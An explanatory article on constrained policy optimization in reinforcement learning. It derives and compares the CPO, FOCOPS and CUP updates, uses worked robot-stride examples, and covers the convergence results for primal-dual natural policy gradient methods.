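# Two-stage policy updates for constrained reinforcement learning: FOCOPS and CUP

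## What is constrained policy optimization, and why split its update into two stages?

Constrained policy optimization is a branch of reinforcement learning, the field in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The constrained branch adds a cost, whose expected total must stay below a fixed limit. This suits tasks that a reward alone describes badly. For example, a robot arm should assemble a part without hitting anyone nearby. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm of the same name, CPO. Two later algorithms, FOCOPS (First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space, 2020) and CUP (Constrained Update Projection, 2022), build on CPO's formulation and split each update of the agent's behaviour into two stages.

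### A robot with a speed limit

*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) gives a simple example, in which simulated robots learn to walk under a speed limit. The robot earns reward for walking and incurs a cost equal to its speed at every time step. To set the limit, Zhang, Vuong and Ross trained an agent without the constraint for a million samples and took half the cost it incurred.

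The formal version of such a task is a constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $s$ (the positions and velocities of the robot's joints, say), a set of actions $a$ (the torques on its motors), the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R$, a cost function $C$ and a limit $b$. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ assigns a probability to each action in each state. The return of a policy and its cost return are expected discounted sums over a run:

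$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later steps count for less. The task is to maximise $J(\pi)$ over all policies with $J_C(\pi)\le b$. There can be several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough for what follows.

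This constraint is weak because it limits only the average of a discounted total over many runs. A robot may satisfy it by sprinting for a while and then standing still, or by moving slowly on most runs and far too fast on a few.

Subtracting a multiple of the cost from the reward could replace the constraint, but the right multiple depends on the task and is hard to guess, whereas a cost limit can come directly from someone who knows what is safe. Achiam and colleagues tested such penalties on a task where a four-legged robot is rewarded for running in a circle but should stay inside a narrower safe zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot sought reward but incurred very high costs, and with a coefficient of 5, it avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward.

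Linear programming finds the best policy exactly for a small, finite problem with known transition probabilities. It can't handle a problem like controlling a walking robot, where the policy is instead a neural network $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$. Each training iteration runs the current policy $\pi_k$ to collect data, then uses the data to compute a somewhat better policy $\pi_{k+1}$.

### Advantages, state visits and KL divergence

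Each of these steps uses three standard functions. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onward under policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent first takes action $a$. The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, is how much more reward an action brings than the policy's average action in that state. The cost advantage $A_C^\pi$ has the same definition with cost in place of reward.

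Suppose in some state the robot takes a long stride or a short one with equal probability. The long stride leads to an expected future reward of 12 and the short one to 8, so the state has value 10 and the advantages are +2 and −2. If their expected future costs are 9 and 3, the cost advantages are +3 and −3. Advantages always average to zero over the policy's own choices.

The state visitation distribution records where a policy spends its time:

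$$d^\pi(s)=\frac{\Pr_\pi(s_0=s)+\gamma\,\Pr_\pi(s_1=s)+\gamma^2\,\Pr_\pi(s_2=s)+\cdots}{1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots}.$$

The denominator, which equals $1/(1-\gamma)$, makes the probabilities sum to one.

These methods measure how far one policy is from another with the KL divergence between their action probabilities, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, which is zero when the two distributions are equal. It is not symmetric. For example, if $p=(0.5,\,0.5)$ and $q=(0.9,\,0.1)$, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ is about 0.51 and $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ is about 0.37. The order matters most when one distribution gives an action zero probability, because $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ is infinite if $p$ gives some probability to an action to which $q$ gives none. CPO puts the new policy first, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)$, so the new policy cannot take actions that the current policy never takes, for which there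 are no data. Its unconstrained predecessor TRPO, from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), puts the old policy first, as presented in *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). For very small steps, the two orders give nearly the same value.

No one knows the true advantages of a walking robot, so an algorithm has to estimate them. The usual method is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues developed in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). A second network $V$ learns to predict values. Its one-step prediction error is $\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$, the amount by which a step turned out better than $V$ predicted, and GAE adds up these errors with shrinking weights:

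$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}})^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

At $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}=1$ the sum equals the observed discounted return minus $V(s_t)$. Errors in $V$ then don't bias the policy gradient, but the estimate is noisy because it includes the randomness of every later step. At $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}=0$ only one step's error remains, which is much less noisy but biased whenever $V$ is wrong. Zhang and colleagues set the parameter to 0.95 for both reward and cost. The cost version needs a third network to predict future cost.

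### Judging a policy that does not exist yet

Advantages describe single actions. An identity that Kakade and Langford proved in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002) connects them to the return of a whole policy. For any two policies $\pi'$ and $\pi$,

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

The proof follows a run of the new policy $\pi'$ and tracks the reward plus the change in the old policy's value at each step, $R_t+\gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})-V^\pi(s_t)$. Given the state and action, the expectation of this quantity is $A^\pi(s_t,a_t)$. When we sum it over the run with discounting, the value terms cancel in pairs, leaving the total discounted reward minus $V^\pi(s_0)$. The average of the total discounted reward over runs is $J(\pi')$, and the average of $V^\pi(s_0)$ is $J(\pi)$. The same argument with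 costs gives $J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)$ in terms of $A_C^\pi$.

The identity is exact but nearly useless as it stands for choosing an update, because the expectation is over states that $\pi'$ visits, and $\pi'$ is the policy we are trying to find. Yang, Ji and colleagues point this out in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022), the paper that introduced CUP. Using the identity to compare a thousand candidate policies would require running each one on a robot, including some that would far exceed the speed limit.

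We can avoid this problem by replacing $d^{\pi'}$ with $d^{\pi_k}$, the distribution of states that the current policy visited while collecting its data. The actions must still follow $\pi'$, so we multiply each recorded advantage by $\pi'(a|s)/\pi_k(a|s)$, which gives more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often than the current one. The result is a surrogate, an estimate of the new policy's return or cost that uses only old data.

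The surrogate doesn't account for how changing the policy changes the states the agent visits. A robot that starts taking longer strides will soon be moving faster than it ever did in the old data, and the surrogate leaves out what happens at those speeds. The resulting error is small when the policy changes only slightly. Kakade and Langford considered a new policy that follows $\pi'$ with probability $\alpha$ and $\pi$ otherwise. They showed that the surrogate matches the change in return up to an error of order $\alpha^2$, so halving $\alpha$ reduces the error to about a quarter.

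### The CPO problem and its guarantee

CPO turns this into an optimisation problem. At each update it seeks the policy $\pi$, among those the network can represent, that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le b,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)[s]\big]\le\delta.$$

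The update maximises the surrogate reward while keeping the surrogate cost within the limit and the new policy inside the trust region, the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the current one is at most $\delta$. The trust region is needed because the surrogates are accurate only near the current policy.

Achiam and colleagues had first derived a stricter update, with a penalty on divergence instead of a trust region. In theory that version never lowers the return and never breaks the limit, provided the starting policy respects it. For discount factors near 1, though, the penalty is so steep that the policy might barely move. The trust region allows larger steps at the price of a weaker promise. If $\pi_{k+1}$ solves the problem above exactly, then

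$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le b+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad \epsilon_C=\max_s\Big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{k+1}}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\Big|.$$

The first term comes from the cost constraint. The second bounds the error from using states visited by $\pi_k$ instead of the new policy. This term grows with the distance between the two policies, which the trust region caps, and with $\epsilon_C$, the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The proof holds for any set of policies that contains $\pi_k$, not only neural networks.

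Zhang and colleagues ran CPO with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, which makes the second term of the bound about 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. The cost limits in their walking tasks lie between 20 and 152, so unless $\epsilon_C$ is tiny, the bound permits a cost return many times the limit. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends CPO's analysis to a different kind of constraint, also notes that such bounds loosen as $\gamma$ approaches 1 unless $\delta$ shrinks to match. The bound is more useful for showing how step size and horizon drive violations than for certifying that a robot is safe.

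A matching guarantee limits any fall in the return to a similar amount. Its proof compares the new policy with the option of keeping the current one, so the current policy must already be within the cost limit.

### Putting a price on the cost

The standard way to handle such a problem is with a Lagrange multiplier $\nu\ge 0$, which replaces the constraint with a penalty on each unit of cost. Instead of maximising $J$ subject to $J_C\le b$, we maximise $J(\pi)-\nu\,(J_C(\pi)-b)$ over policies and minimise it over $\nu$. When the cost is over the limit, the minimisation raises $\nu$, which makes high-cost actions less attractive. When the cost is under the limit, $\nu$ falls towards zero. At the solution, either $\nu$ is zero or the cost equals the limit. For the robot above, the long stride has a net advantage of $2-3\nu$ over the short one, so it is better as long as $\nu$ is below two thirds.

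The simplest algorithms apply this directly. They improve the policy on the priced objective for a while, then adjust the price by $\nu\leftarrow\max(0,\;\nu+\alpha(J_C(\pi_k)-b))$ with some step size $\alpha$, and go round again. TRPO-Lagrangian does so with TRPO's trust-region step. PPO-Lagrangian uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a cheaper method that ignores any gain from moving the ratio $\pi_\theta(a|s)/\pi_k(a|s)$ outside a narrow band around 1. Both serve as baselines in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. (Their appendix prints the price term with a plus sign, which in a maximisation would reward cost; the main text has the minus sign.)

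A penalty weight that adjusts gradually can lag behind the policy. Achiam and colleagues tested a method of this type, with the same trust-region steps as CPO, on the four-legged robot in the circle task. Costs stayed near the limit until the robot learned to run, around iteration 350, and then spiked because the weight rose too slowly. Starting with a high weight of 1,000 kept simpler point-mass agents within the limit, but it could also substantially reduce their reward.

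### How CPO solves the problem, and where it errs

CPO computes a new price from scratch at every update. To do so it has to solve the one-step problem in terms of the network's weights, and for a network that problem is intractable as written. CPO therefore replaces it with a simpler one near the current weights $\theta_k$. A first-order Taylor expansion turns the surrogate reward and the surrogate cost into linear functions of the weights, with gradients $g$ and $g_C$. The KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at $\theta_k$, so its expansion begins at second order, $\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^\top H(\theta-\theta_k)$, where $H$ is the Fisher information matrix (roughly, how sensitive the action probabilities are to each pair of weights). The simplified problem has the solution

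$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\frac{1}{\lambda}\,H^{-1}\,(g-\nu\,g_C).$$

Here $\nu$ is the price of cost, and $\lambda$ is the multiplier on the trust region: the larger it is, the shorter the step.

$H^{-1}$ is awkward to compute because $H$ is so large. Achiam and colleagues' humanoid robot has 102 state variables and 10 action dimensions, and its policy network has hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The network therefore has about 9,000 weights, which gives $H$ about 81 million entries, and modern networks are far larger. Like TRPO, CPO avoids inverting $H$ by using the conjugate gradient method, which approximates $H^{-1}g$ through repeated products of $H$ with a vector, without forming $H$ itself. According to *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, each product takes about as much computation as a gradient, and a naive implementation would spend over 90% of its computation on these products.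 Using a tenth of the data for them reduces their total computation to roughly that of one ordinary gradient. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), however, lists the products and the extra policy evaluations among the reasons TRPO still requires considerable computation.

Because CPO computes its step from an approximation, the step may violate the constraints. CPO checks it on the collected data and, if necessary, shortens it repeatedly until the surrogate cost and the KL divergence are acceptable. Sometimes the policy is so far over the cost limit that no step within the trust region would bring the linearised cost back under it. CPO then takes a recovery step, which moves the policy in the direction that lowers cost and ignores reward for that update.

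Zhang and colleagues identify three sources of error in CPO: sampling error from a finite batch of runs, the Taylor approximations, and the inexact inverse. They argue that the resulting recovery steps and shortened steps waste data and do not always work. Yang and colleagues add that nobody had bounded the gap between the surrogates and their Taylor approximations. The surrogates also have an error of their own because they use the old policy's states, and it would remain even if CPO solved its problem perfectly. The worst-case bound covers only this last error. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* points out that the bound leaves out errors in estimated advantages and cost returns.

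Even so, CPO kept the cost close to the limit on every task in its original paper, and almost exactly at the limit on the simplest ones. On most tasks, the experiments made the constraint stricter by adding the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon to the cost, but CPO also came close to the true limit without this addition. The case for a different method rests more on CPO's complexity and the reward it gives up than on large violations of the cost limit.

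### Two ways to divide the update

Constrained policy updates are difficult largely because they must increase reward, keep cost acceptable, take a small step, and produce a policy that a particular network can represent, all at once. The one-step problem is convex in the action probabilities, which makes it comparatively easy to solve in those terms, but it is not convex in the network weights. Projection-based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO), which *GUARD* (2023) reviews, had already separated reward from cost by first improving the policy and then correcting any constraint violation, but it kept the second-order approximations in both stages. FOCOPS and CUP each divide the update so that ordinary gradient steps suffice.

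FOCOPS first solves the one-step problem over all possible policies, whether or not the network can represent them. The solution has an explicit formula, apart from the values of two multipliers. FOCOPS then fits the network to this solution by minimising the KL divergence between the network's policy and the solution.

CUP uses a policy network in both stages. The first stage improves the reward, and the resulting intermediate policy may exceed the cost limit $b$. The second stage projects that policy back onto the constraint set by finding the closest network policy whose estimated cost is within $b$.

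## What is the best constraint-satisfying update if the policy can be any distribution?

The first stage of FOCOPS solves CPO's one-step problem over all possible policies. Zhang and colleagues name the solution the optimal update policy, $\pi^*$. Their Theorem 1 gives its form:

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{\pi_k(a|s)}{Z_{\lambda,\nu}(s)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{A(s,a)-\nu A_C(s,a)}{\lambda}\Big).$$

Here $A$ and $A_C$ are the advantage and cost advantage under the current policy $\pi_k$, $\nu$ is the weight on cost, and $\lambda$ controls how far the policy moves. $Z_{\lambda,\nu}(s)$ makes the probabilities in state $s$ sum to one. The update multiplies each action's current probability by a factor that is large when the action brings a lot of reward for little cost. The theorem assumes that the current policy is within its cost limit.

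### Why the problem is convex

We can collect the constants in the cost constraint into one number, $\tilde b=(1-\gamma)(b-J_C(\pi_k))$, which is the room left under the limit, rescaled to match an average over states. The cost constraint becomes $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}[A_C(s,a)]\le\tilde b$, while the surrogate reward and the trust region are the same as in CPO's problem.

The unknowns are the probabilities $\pi(a|s)$, one for each state and action. The states come from $d^{\pi_k}$, which does not depend on the unknowns, so the objective and the left side of the cost constraint are both weighted sums of them. The KL divergence is a sum of terms $\pi\log(\pi/\pi_k)$, each with second derivative $1/\pi > 0$, so the trust region is a convex set. The update therefore maximises a linear function over a convex set, and every local maximum is also a global one.

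The true return is not linear in the policy's action probabilities, because changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits. The surrogate ignores this change, which is its main inaccuracy. Ignoring it also makes the surrogate linear, which allows an exact solution.

In a convex problem, we can usually replace the constraints with penalties weighted by Lagrange multipliers without changing the optimal value. The standard requirement is Slater's condition: some policy must satisfy every constraint strictly, except that linear constraints may hold with equality. The current policy meets this condition because its KL divergence from itself is zero, which is below $\delta$, and we assume it satisfies the linear cost constraint. The exception matters in practice because a well-trained policy's cost is often right at the limit.

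With Slater's condition in place, we can form the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi,\lambda,\nu)=\lambda\delta+\nu\tilde b+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[A-\nu A_C]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)[s]\Big]$$

and solve the problem in either order: maximise over $\pi$ for fixed prices, then minimise over $\lambda,\nu\ge0$.

### Solving one state at a time

For fixed prices, the probabilities in one state appear only in that state's term of the Lagrangian. The maximisation therefore splits into a separate small problem for each state. (States that $\pi_k$ never visits have zero weight, so any choice there is optimal.) Leaving out $s$, each small problem is

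$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_a \pi(a)\Big[A(a)-\nu A_C(a)-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_k(a)}\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a\pi(a)=1.$$

Zhang and colleagues attach a further multiplier $\zeta$ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(a)$ to zero gives

$$A(a)-\nu A_C(a)-\lambda\Big(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_k(a)}+1\Big)+\zeta=0,$$

and therefore

$$\pi(a)=\pi_k(a)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{A(a)-\nu A_C(a)}{\lambda}\Big)\exp\!\Big(\frac{\zeta}{\lambda}-1\Big).$$

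The last factor is the same for every action, so it must be the normalising constant $1/Z$, where $Z=\sum_a\pi_k(a)\exp((A(a)-\nu A_C(a))/\lambda)$. No probability is negative, because exponentials are positive.

The published proof contains small errors that don't affect the theorem. It has $\zeta/\lambda+1$ in the exponent where $\zeta/\lambda-1$ belongs, and then renames that sum $Z$, although $Z$ is $\exp(1-\zeta/\lambda)$. Its statement that $\zeta$ is positive is also wrong, because a multiplier on an equality constraint can have either sign. The documentation of OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, repeats these errors.

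There is also a way to confirm the result without $\zeta$. Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ shows that, for any policy $\pi$ in that state,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[A-\nu A_C]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)=\lambda\log Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So $\pi^*$ is the only maximiser, and the maximum is $\lambda\log Z$. The same argument works for continuous actions if we replace the sums with integrals.

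### Finding the two prices

Putting this maximum back into the Lagrangian leaves the dual problem:

$$\min_{\lambda,\nu\ge0}\;\lambda\delta+\nu\tilde b+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}[\log Z_{\lambda,\nu}(s)].$$

A problem with an unknown for every state and action now has only two unknowns. The derivatives of the dual objective are easy to interpret:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\nu}=\tilde b-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi^*}[A_C],\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial\lambda}=\delta-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_k)[s]\big].$$

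Each partial derivative is the slack in one constraint. If $\pi^*$ exceeds the cost limit at the current multipliers, the derivative with respect to $\nu$ is negative, so the minimum lies at a higher $\nu$. Similarly, if $\pi^*$ is outside the trust region, the minimum lies at a higher $\lambda$. At the solution, each multiplier is either zero or large enough that its constraint holds with equality.

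Corollary 2 of Zhang et al. gives the derivative for $\nu$ but misprints $A_C$ as $A$. The correct term, $A_C$, appears in the proof. Implementing the printed formula would make $\nu$, the weight on cost, respond to reward.

With $m$ costs instead of one, the exponent contains $\sum_i\nu_iA_{C_i}$ in place of $\nu A_C$. The dual has a term $\nu_i\tilde b_i$ for each cost, so it has $m+1$ unknowns. The Slater argument now requires the current policy to satisfy every limit.

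The dual has only two variables, $\lambda$ and $\nu$, but evaluating it can take a lot of computation. $Z(s)$ is a sum over all actions in a state, and for a robot with several motors it is an integral over all combinations of torques. In practice, FOCOPS therefore sets $\lambda$ and $\nu$ with methods that need less computation.

### A robot with three strides

Suppose a robot is always in the same state and can take a long, medium or short stride. The discount factor is 0, so only the immediate step counts and the surrogates are exact. The current policy chooses each stride with probability 1/3, and its cost is at the limit, so $\tilde b=0$. The advantages are $A=(1.5,\,0,\,-1.5)$ and the cost advantages are $A_C=(1,\,-0.2,\,-0.8)$. Both average to zero over the current policy. We fix $\lambda=1.5$ and then work out which trust region it corresponds to.

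If we ignore cost by setting $\nu=0$, the exponents are $A/\lambda=(1,\,0,\,-1)$. Their exponentials are 2.718, 1 and 0.368, which sum to 4.086. Dividing by the sum gives the probabilities (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). Expected reward rises by $1.5\times(0.665-0.090)\approx0.863$. But expected cost rises by $0.665-0.2\times0.245-0.8\times0.090\approx0.544$, which puts the robot over its limit.

Expected cost falls steadily as $\nu$ rises, so a simple search finds the value that brings it back to the limit, $\nu\approx1.597$. The net advantages $A-\nu A_C$ are then about (−0.097, 0.319, −0.222). Dividing by 1.5 and exponentiating gives 0.937, 1.237 and 0.862, with sum 3.037, so the probabilities are (0.309, 0.407, 0.284). Expected cost is unchanged and expected reward rises by 0.037. The medium stride becomes more likely, while the long stride becomes less likely despite having the highest reward,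 because its cost is too high at this $\nu$.

The KL divergence of this policy from the current one is 0.0125, so $\lambda=1.5$ is the right multiplier for a trust region of $\delta=0.0125$. We can check this with the dual, whose value should equal the gain in reward. Here $Z=3.037/3\approx1.0123$, and $1.5\times0.0125+0+1.5\times\log1.0123\approx0.037$, as expected. (Taking the printed definition $Z=\zeta/\lambda+1$ literally would give $Z\approx1.99$ and probabilities that sum to about 0.51.)

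| Setting | Long, medium, short | Change in reward | Change in cost | KL from current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\lambda=1.5$, $\nu=0$ | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | +0.863 | +0.544 | 0.266 |
| $\lambda=1.5$, $\nu\approx1.60$ | 0.309, 0.407, 0.284 | +0.037 | 0 | 0.012 |
| $\lambda=1.5$, $\nu=10$ | 0.000, 0.047, 0.953 | −1.429 | −0.772 | 0.907 |
| $\lambda\to0$, $\nu\to1.25$ | 0.167, 0.833, 0 | +0.250 | 0 | 0.648 |

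### What the prices do at their extremes

At $\nu=0$ the update does not depend on cost. As $\nu$ grows with $\lambda$ fixed, nearly all the probability moves to the action with the lowest cost advantage, whatever its reward. In the table, the robot already takes the short stride 95% of the time at $\nu=10$.

As $\lambda$ grows with $\nu$ fixed, $\pi^*$ approaches the current policy $\pi_k$, so it becomes more exploratory only if $\pi_k is. If $\pi_k$ takes one action 99% of the time, $\pi^*$ does nearly the same when $\lambda$ is very large. Zhang and colleagues describe a small $\lambda$ as giving a greedy policy and a large one as giving a more exploratory policy, but this does not always hold.

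At the other end, a tiny $\lambda$ with a fixed $\nu$ puts all the probability on the action with the highest net advantage. But if we adjust $\nu$ to keep the cost at its limit, the policy may have to stay random, as in the last row of the table. There, the robot's best policy within the limit takes the long stride one time in six and the medium stride otherwise. At $\nu=1.25$ these two strides have the same net advantage, 0.25, so the cost constraint, rather than $\nu$ alone, determines how often to take each one.

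This policy has a KL divergence of 0.648 from the current one. If $\delta$ is larger than that, the trust region has no effect, the optimal $\lambda$ is zero, and the formula in Theorem 1 would divide by zero. The formula therefore applies only when the trust region limits the update, which is the normal case with the small values of $\delta$ used in practice.

### When the current policy is over the limit

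CPO's worst-case cost bound also holds for $\pi^*$, because Achiam and colleagues proved it for any set of policies that contains $\pi_k$. Zhang and colleagues' version averages the cost advantage in $\epsilon_C$ over an unspecified $\pi$, which should be $\pi^*$. In the three-stride example, $\gamma=0$, so the bound equals the cost limit. The bound applies to the ideal policy, and a network fitted to that policy may have a higher cost.

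Theorem 1 assumes that the current policy is within its cost limit, but training can easily start from one that exceeds it. The consequences depend on how far over the limit the policy is. Suppose the three-stride robot has the trust region $\delta=0.0125$ and its current cost is 0.05 too high. Some policies in the trust region lower the cost by more than 0.05, so Slater's condition still holds, and the formula for $\pi^*$ and the cost bound remain correct. But the surrogate reward may now fall, because leaving the policy unchanged is no longer allowed. Here, the best permitted policy lowers it by about 0.047.

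Now suppose the current cost exceeds its limit by 0.2. The largest reduction that any policy in the trust region can achieve is about 0.117, so no policy satisfies both constraints and $\pi^*$ does not exist. The dual objective is then unbounded below. If $\lambda$ and $\nu$ grow together with $\nu/\lambda\approx0.217$, it falls by about 0.083 for each unit increase in $\nu$. A program minimizing the dual would keep increasing $\lambda$ and $\nu$ without converging.

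The limiting policy is still useful. As both multipliers grow with their ratio fixed, the reward term vanishes from the exponent and the formula approaches $\pi_k(a)\exp(-0.217\,A_C(a))$, suitably normalised. The result is (0.265, 0.344, 0.391), the policy in the trust region with the lowest cost. This policy is the counterpart of CPO's recovery step. Achiam and colleagues justify that step by a similar limit, in which CPO's update approaches the recovery direction as the overlap between the trust region and the constraint set shrinks to nothing.

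FOCOPS has no explicit recovery step. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the starting policy exceeds the cost limit in one of their tasks, a swimming robot. They report that the rising penalty on cost brought the policy within the limit after some number of iterations. Theorem 1 doesn't explain this recovery because it doesn't cover the early updates.

### The same update from natural policy gradients

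Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reached the same formula in a different way in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, which extends a method they first published in 2020. The method takes natural gradient steps on the Lagrangian (the gradient times the inverse Fisher matrix, as in CPO) and adjusts the Lagrange multiplier gradually, as the Lagrangian methods do.

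Their main result concerns the tabular case, with finitely many states and actions and a separate weight $\theta_{s,a}$ for each pair. The policy is a softmax, $\pi(a|s)\propto\exp(\theta_{s,a})$, which can represent any policy that gives every action some probability. In this case the (pseudo-)inverse of the Fisher matrix cancels the state distribution from the gradient, and a natural gradient step with step size $\eta$ reduces to

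$$\theta_{s,a}\;\leftarrow\;\theta_{s,a}+\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\big(A(s,a)-\nu A_C(s,a)\big).$$

Ding and colleagues write the constraint as a utility that must stay above a threshold, so their formula has a plus sign. A cost is a negative utility, which gives the minus sign here. Exponentiating both sides and normalising turns the step into

$$\pi_{k+1}(a|s)=\frac{\pi_k(a|s)}{Z(s)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\big(A(s,a)-\nu A_C(s,a)\big)\Big).$$

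This is Theorem 1's formula with $\lambda=(1-\gamma)/\eta$. For a tabular softmax policy, the first stage of FOCOPS is therefore a natural gradient step, and the second stage is unnecessary because the table can already represent $\pi^*$.

CPO's step has the same form, so for a tabular softmax policy it also reweights the current probabilities by an exponential of $A-\nu A_C$. CPO and FOCOPS can still choose different multipliers, because CPO computes them from Taylor approximations. Much of the difference between the two algorithms, though, appears only when a network replaces the table.

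The connection also brings a guarantee about true returns. Ding and colleagues show that, for an update of this form,

$$J(\pi_{k+1})-\nu J_C(\pi_{k+1})\;\ge\;J(\pi_k)-\nu J_C(\pi_k)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[\log Z(s_0)],$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. The last term is never negative, because the advantages average to zero under $\pi_k$ and the exponential is convex. The surrogate's error does not enter, because the update improves the average net advantage in every state, so it makes no difference which states the new policy visits. No trust region is needed either.

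The guarantee covers only the reward minus $\nu$ times the cost, not either quantity by itself. If an update raises the cost, the reward must rise by at least $\nu$ times that increase, and if it lowers the cost, the reward may fall by up to $\nu$ times the decrease.

### What happens when the update is repeated

A good single step does not guarantee that a long series of steps leads to the best policy. For their own algorithm, Ding and colleagues prove that it does so on average. They assume exact advantages, per-step rewards and costs between 0 and 1, and some policy that beats the cost limit by a margin $\xi>0$. After $T$ updates, the average shortfall in return satisfies

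$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(J(\pi_{\mathrm{best}})-J(\pi_t)\big)\le\frac{7}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{best}}$ is the best policy within the limit. The average violation shrinks at the same rate, with $2/\xi+4\xi$ in place of 7. The sizes of the state and action sets do not appear, which is surprising, because the return is not concave in the weights and the set of weights that satisfy the limit is not convex.

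The constants are large, though. With $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is $70{,}000/\sqrt T$, while no policy's return can exceed 100. The bound is therefore uninformative until about 490,000 updates, and bringing it down to 1 takes 4.9 billion. It is best understood as a proof that the method approaches the right solution, rather than as an estimate of how many updates it needs.

The bound also averages over all the policies produced during training, so a policy far below the limit can offset one far above it. In the three-stride robot example, suppose $\nu$ starts at zero and $\lambda=1.5$. The first update gives the policy from the table whose cost is 0.544 over the limit. $\nu$ then stays at zero because its update uses the cost of the starting policy, which was exactly at the limit. A second policy update takes the cost to 0.831 over the limit before $\nu$ starts to rise. Ding and colleagues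 show that a slightly stricter limit brings the average violation to zero, but individual policies can still exceed the original limit.

If we instead solve for the correct $\nu$ at every update, as in Theorem 1, the robot stays exactly at its limit. After ten such updates with $\lambda=1.5$, its probabilities are about (0.173, 0.815, 0.012), and its reward has risen by 0.241 out of a possible 0.25. This works so well because there is only one state and the surrogates have no error. For longer tasks, Ding and colleagues count FOCOPS and CPO among the methods that still lack theoretical guarantees. Their own theorem covers a multiplier that changes gradually, and when a network replaces the table, the theorem holds only up to the network's error.

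Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later addressed the gap between the average and the final policy in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*. They argue that averages are a poor guarantee for safety-critical systems because averaging hides such oscillations. They also warn against finding the right Lagrange multiplier and then solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with it. At the optimal multiplier of 1.25, the medium stride is no better than the long one for the three-stride robot, so an ordinary algorithm might always choose the long stride, which would put the robot's cost 1 above the limit.

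One of their two methods changes the update only slightly. In each state it still maximises the reward advantage minus the cost advantage weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, with a KL penalty, as FOCOPS does. It adds a bonus for actions that the current policy rarely takes, keeps every probability above a small minimum, and damps the multiplier with a quadratic term. With these changes, the individual policies converge to the best policy within the cost limit. The other method uses an optimistic gradient, which predicts the next change in the gradient from the last one. It converges faster, at a rate that depends on the problem. With either method, the final policy can satisfy the limit exactly if the algorithm aims for a slightly stricter one.

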